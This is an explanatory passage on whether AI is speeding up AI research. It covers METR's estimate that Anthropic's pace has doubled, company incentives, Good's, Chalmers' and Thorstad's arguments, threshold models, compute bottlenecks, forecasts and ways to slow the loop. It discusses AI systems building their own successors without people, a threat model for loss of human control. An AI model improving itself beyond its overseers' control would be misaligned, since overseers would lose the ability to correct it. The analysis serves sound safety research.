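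Agents beat people on Anthropic's problem and did far worse than people on Epoch AI's, although both problems had a measurable goal. This may be because some problems can be solved by trying many small variations on known ideas, while others need an idea that is hard to reach by small steps. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much of their progress depends on each kind of work. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Anthropic is right, agents could speed up research a great deal even if they remain poor at writing original papers.

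### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning if automated research caused it. In its August risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, Anthropic concluded that it hadn't reached that point, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that Mythos Preview had arrived several months ahead of the earlier trend, but attributed this to something other than AI's help with research.

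METR based its November estimate on later data, including data from three internal models that finished training between July and October. It relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had published lower estimates only weeks earlier, of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

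The result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 12 points a year rather than 10, a rise of 19 points would be a speed-up of only about 1.6. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most, so the index may exaggerate progress on messier work.

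The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that more training compute isn't the explanation, because Anthropic's compute was growing no faster than before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain how long it had lasted. METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was responsible for a smaller share in late 2025. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, and readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed it from the published version.

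On METR's central figures, Anthropic may be just short of its own threshold. Doubling the pace adds one extra year of progress per year. If AI is responsible for 80% of that extra year, the pace due to AI is 1.8 times the old one instead of 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The baseline years also included some help from AI, so a comparison with research done entirely by people would give a larger number. The range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether the company has reached the threshold.

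The doubling applies only to Anthropic, since METR didn't examine other companies in this assessment. Most of it came from people using AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that AI was not yet making its main contributions on its own, although METR saw signs that this might soon change.

### What the companies stand to gain

Nearly all these figures come from companies that profit when people believe them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in its essay *The work now within reach*, where it argues that customers will spend more as its models become more capable. In July it had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues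 point out that the 81-page technical document published with the model doesn't mention this.

The companies also have reasons to understate the speed-up. Anthropic has said that by the time the pace doubles, it plans to have completed several expensive security projects and to be keeping and analysing records of all its critical AI development. A lower estimate gives it more time to do this. Governments may regulate a company more strictly if they believe its AI is starting to build itself. So readers can't correct for the companies' interests just by assuming that every number is too high.

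The simple counts are probably accurate, because a company that misstates a figure in a securities filing can face legal trouble, and its own engineers would notice. The larger problem is that companies choose what to count and which experiments to describe. METR warned in a July post that reports of AI's contributions to research favour the successes. Anthropic's April project is impressive, but nobody can calculate how often agents succeed at such projects without knowing how many Anthropic tried.

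When a company reports results that weaken its own case, they deserve more trust than its headline numbers. For example, Anthropic chose to report that its agents' method transferred poorly to large models, and OpenAI chose to disclose how often people stepped in.

METR's independence helps only partly. Anthropic invited METR in, allowed it to reach its own conclusions and then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was causing the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That argument is reasonable, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much evidence the company removed for each reason.

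## Would the speed-up feed on itself?

METR estimates that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, the pace could now hold steady, fall back as the easy improvements run out, or double again because better models speed up the work on their successors. Only the last would be self-sustaining acceleration, and only if it continued without more chips or staff. Anthropic's compute grew throughout the period METR studied, so the doubling can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

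### Good's argument

I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an accelerating loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has two premises:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.

An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

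It follows from the premises that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than people. If people designed the first one, it should be able to design a better one. But the premises don't establish how much better each new machine will be or how long it will take to design.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes how the gains might shrink. The first machine might design one that is 10% more intelligent, which then designs one that is 5% more intelligent still, with the gain halving each time. However long the series continued, no machine in it would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Progress would also slow drastically if each gain stayed at 10% but each design took twice as long as the last.

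Equal percentage gains at regular intervals wouldn't raise the growth rate either. Machines that improved by 10% a year would be about 117 times as capable after 50 years, but they would still be improving by 10% a year. A gain that large is surely enough to leave people far behind, so Good's conclusion about human intelligence could be right even if the growth rate never rose.

### The threshold for acceleration

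Cunningham and colleagues replace Good's "unquestionably" with a condition that researchers could try to measure. In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency affects later research in two ways. Past discoveries affect new ones directly, making them easier by providing tools or harder by using up the simplest ideas. Greater efficiency also produces more capable models from the same compute, and those models help to find the next improvement. Progress accelerates if

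direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

where each effect is an elasticity. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency directly increases the output of research by 0.5%. It also makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability increases research output by 0.35%. The total is

0.5 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.2

If each 1% of capability added only 0.15% to research output, the total would be 0.8. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the total can depend on one uncertain link.

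The threshold is 1 because research output here means the absolute amount added to efficiency each month, not the percentage. Going from 1 to 2 adds one unit, while going from 2 to 4 adds two. If research output doubles whenever efficiency doubles, the next doubling takes as long as the last. With a total elasticity of E, output becomes 2ᴱ times as large after each doubling, so the next doubling takes

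2 ÷ 2ᴱ = 2¹⁻ᴱ

times as long as the last. At E = 1.2 that is about 0.87, and at E = 0.8 it is about 1.15. The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months and holds human labour and computing hardware fixed.

| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
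| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

At 1.2, the doublings become short so quickly that even infinitely many of them take a limited time:

12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months

At 0.8, progress continues for as long as the model applies, but it keeps slowing down.

AI could still have a large effect if the total is below the threshold. Suppose the total is 0.8 and automation suddenly makes research ten times faster. The first ten doublings would then take about two years instead of 20. Each doubling would still take longer than the one before, but a society trying to adapt to them might hardly notice the slowdown.

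### Why progress wouldn't become infinite in month 93

Nobody expects infinitely many doublings, so the formula has to stop working before month 93. Similar formulas have failed before. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating for a long time, but it later slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

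In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, is likely to set an earlier limit. In the example above, the 50th doubling would take about ten hours, but pre-training a large model takes weeks or months. A laboratory might fit several doublings into one training run, but if every round takes at least a month, it can complete at most 12 rounds a year. Each round's gain is finite, however large, so progress can't become infinite by any date.

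Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if generations shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, fit into two years. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that progress becomes infinite in a finite time if the total length is finite, and doesn't if it is infinite, provided that the total gain has no upper limit.

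An agent can already rewrite its scaffold in seconds, while improving pre-training takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest of these improvement loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, because each covers only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research.

He considers a less extreme course plausible. Growth would start at the rate that human researchers can sustain, then speed up as AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth would continue at a steady but much higher rate until capabilities approach some limit. That limit might come from chip design, the type of algorithm or the available data, and it could be far below what physics allows.

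### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For this purpose they rearranged the condition as

return to research × extra research per index point × index points from extra efficiency > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithmic efficiency grows with how fast the inputs to research grow. They put both at about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. For the last term they used 6.5, meaning that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. The middle term therefore has to exceed

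1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example. By this estimate, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Cunningham and colleagues combined this gap with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the company's March 2026 survey:

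4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is about 9% per point. To average 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

This is weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it refers to Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. It also leaves out the experiments that research depends on. Correcting these problems would probably bring the figure below 9%.

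The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple, the return to research is

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1

and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs are growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

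The loop is also probably getting stronger. The 9% average covers 16 points and includes early models that helped researchers very little, so the latest points may each have added much more. In October, Anthropic's staff gave a productivity figure twice the one they had given for an earlier model. If the two models were fewer than five points apart, the gain per point was above 15%. Those informal polls deserve little weight, but better measurements could show the same trend.

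### Temporary spurts

The threshold describes the loop at one moment, but the loop can strengthen or weaken as research continues. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that AI may produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

One cause is that AI may speed up only part of the work, which limits the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. If training a model takes two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one, the total cost stays above $50 million, so overall efficiency can't double. The spurt continues only if AI learns to improve the other process too.

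Some kinds of improvement are also tightly limited. If code uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, the code can become at most twice as fast on that chip. A better training method may allow much larger gains, but it is harder to test.

Some evidence suggests that agents quickly use up the improvements they can find. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the NanoGPT contest, in which agents could spend increasing amounts on speeding up training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Based on contestants' estimates, human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a small and heavily studied problem, so agents may not always stop early, but it shows that their first few successes can be a poor guide to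 their later progress.

### Faster at research but not at everything

The loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, so a system could become extremely good at speeding up training code and still be poor at managing a hospital or learning an unfamiliar job from a few examples. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities.

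Mathematics, much of programming, and other tasks with quick, reliable tests would probably benefit most. The economy might benefit much less, because many valuable tasks don't have such tests. But progress on testable tasks could spread to other tasks. For example, an AI system set up only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

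Ord points out a related problem with models of an intelligence explosion. Many of them measure efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour that a given set of chips can supply. If a system lacks some ability, a billion fast copies of it might still lack that ability. The copies could work on acquiring it, however, so Ord regards these models as something like a lower bound on what AI could do.

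The choice of measure can make an ordinary change look like an explosion. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes has gone from 100 to infinity, while the success rate has risen only from 99% to 100%. METR's "time horizon", a popular measure of how long a task AI can complete, partly behaves this way. It could in theory become infinite once a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it lacked other abilities that people have.

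### Would research run out of compute?

Most new training methods have to be tried on real chips, so a laboratory with a million AI researchers and no extra chips might have far more ideas than it could test. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), describes how widely experts disagree about whether such limits would stop the loop.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI can do the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then make the software more efficient still. Ord shows how this works in a standard economic model of innovation. Suppose that efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Some of them duplicate each other's work, so research goes only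 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62 times as fast. New ideas have also become harder to find, which cuts the percentage gain from any given amount of research to 2^−0.5 ≈ 0.71 of what it was. Together these make the growth rate

1.62 × 0.71 ≈ 1.15

times as high as before, and the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. This is the example with a total elasticity of 1.2 again. Ideas are getting harder to find, but the number of researchers is growing fast enough to make up for it.

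Eth and Davidson also consider the time it takes to train each new generation. If AI keeps making training faster, the time between generations keeps falling too. They don't claim this could go on forever.

The calculation assumes that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they responded. If it is above 1, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits how fast research can go.

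Whitfill and Wu's basic calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. But these companies' models have also grown, so a test on a model close to the largest size now takes much more compute than it used to. When they replaced a company's total compute with the number of large experiments it could run, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

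The two results conflict, and the data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results would change little, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the error could distort both results, especially the second.

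Much depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If ideas that work on a model a thousandth of the size also work at full size, a laboratory can test a thousand of them with the computing power that one full-size test would take. AI researchers could ease the bottleneck by getting better at these predictions. Karpathy's changes carried over to a somewhat larger model, but the method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models didn't carry over cleanly.

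Even a real bottleneck might allow a very large speed-up first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula in which labour and compute both matter and neither can fully replace the other. With equal weight on each, and with labour L and compute K both set to 1 today, the speed of research is

(½K^−0.2 + ½L^−0.2)^−5

If compute stays at 1 and labour grows a thousandfold, research goes about ten times as fast. If labour grows without limit, its term disappears and the speed approaches

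(½)^−5 = 32

which is close to the roughly thirtyfold limit that Forethought gives. The result is very sensitive to the exponents. If −0.2 becomes −1 and −5 becomes −1, which makes labour and compute harder to substitute, the limit is only twofold. Either limit would eventually stop the acceleration, but a thirtyfold speed-up would fit 30 years of progress at the old pace into one year.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. This weakens the argument that better models always need much larger training runs. It may also mean that algorithms have improved faster than people thought, since researchers usually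 estimate algorithmic progress as the gain that training compute can't explain. Faster progress from the same research inputs would lower the 15% threshold.

Kaplan's statement is much weaker evidence about how much compute the experiments to discover those algorithms need. A company could use ever more compute to find a method that lets the final training run use little compute. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

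If compute becomes the limit, more capable AI could also earn the money to buy more of it. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, in which higher revenue pays for more chips and data. The loop could push the total above the threshold even when the software loop alone is too weak, but it works more slowly because someone has to build the chips and power plants. Because AI revenue would fund the extra chips, they wouldn't be an outside input, and the acceleration could still be self-sustaining.

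### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the gains would continue for long enough. Chalmers fills the gap in Good's argument with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever designers become more intelligent, they become proportionally better at designing intelligent machines. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can always produce a successor that is another 10% more intelligent, the gains never shrink.

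He adds that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever or for every kind of machine. It's enough if it holds for one kind over perhaps 100 generations. At 10% each, the last would be

1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800

times as intelligent as the first, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale. Chalmers also offers a version that doesn't rely on a single measure of intelligence. It needs some ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, and a second ability that improves along with it. The second ability might be scientific reasoning, but he doubts that happiness would follow so easily.

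This argument is mainly about whether machines will become far more intelligent than people, and less about how fast. Chalmers expects later steps to be quick because the machines will run on fast hardware, but he counts anything within decades as "soon". Progress could meet that standard without accelerating in Cunningham's sense.

Thorstad rejects the stronger claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Physical resources are limited, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors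 on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell 18-fold.

Thorstad's figures seriously undermine the assumption that each improvement takes the same effort. They don't refute the loop, because the model already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Chips kept improving because companies greatly increased the money and labour they put into research. If better AI can supply the extra research effort by itself, diminishing returns may slow the loop without stopping it. That depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and figures from drug research can't show that for AI.

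Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in compute has produced only linear gains in performance, including in chess. But Ord points out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. This part of Thorstad's argument depends on which measure best represents intelligence, and nobody has shown that either is best.

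Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design. Thorstad objects that one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, can't show that the same will hold over many generations. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

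Thorstad raises a similar objection to the argument by Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, that AI might be easy to improve once it reached the human level. If the first such system were a computer copy of a brain, for example, its developers might soon find ways to simplify it and make it run faster. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough to produce a lasting acceleration.

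*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. This middle position fits the evidence better than a confident prediction on either side. Thorstad shows that nobody has established that growth would keep accelerating for decades, but a company would need only a few years of accelerating growth to produce a very different kind of AI.

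### Forecasts

Forecasts of the loop vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) whether the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. His forecast concerns autonomy, and each successor might still be harder to build than the last.

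Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that AI can improve very quickly where it can check its answers, but weaker evidence that it will do so in every field, because many fields have no equivalent of a proof checker.

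Ege Erdil, a researcher who has studied the returns to research, was more cautious in a debate Patel published later that month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Earlier predictions give reason not to rely heavily on any of these dates. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would occur by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Neither happened. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, a prediction that looks much less safe now. Recent forecasters have far better evidence than Good had, but they still have to guess how strong the loop will be when AI does most of the research,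 because nobody has observed that yet.

### Slowing the loop deliberately

All these models describe what would happen if companies kept going as fast as they could. Chalmers qualifies each step of his argument with "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A company can delay a training run, and a government can restrict chips, electricity or the training itself. One leading company, OpenAI, paused its own training in the summer of 2026.

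Public opposition can have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would slow the loop more if research depends heavily on compute than if software can keep improving on existing chips.

Ord lists other possible restrictions, including required human control, pauses at certain levels of capability, and limits on how much capability may rise each month. A minimum wait of six months between models would limit how short the generation time could get, but each model could still be a larger advance than the last. A monthly limit on capability gains would restrict the size of the advance too, although regulators would need a measure that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

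A three-month pause in training may also delay a company's progress by less than three months if its researchers keep improving their methods, because the next run can use what they find. Its competitors can keep training during the pause unless they agree to stop or a government makes them.
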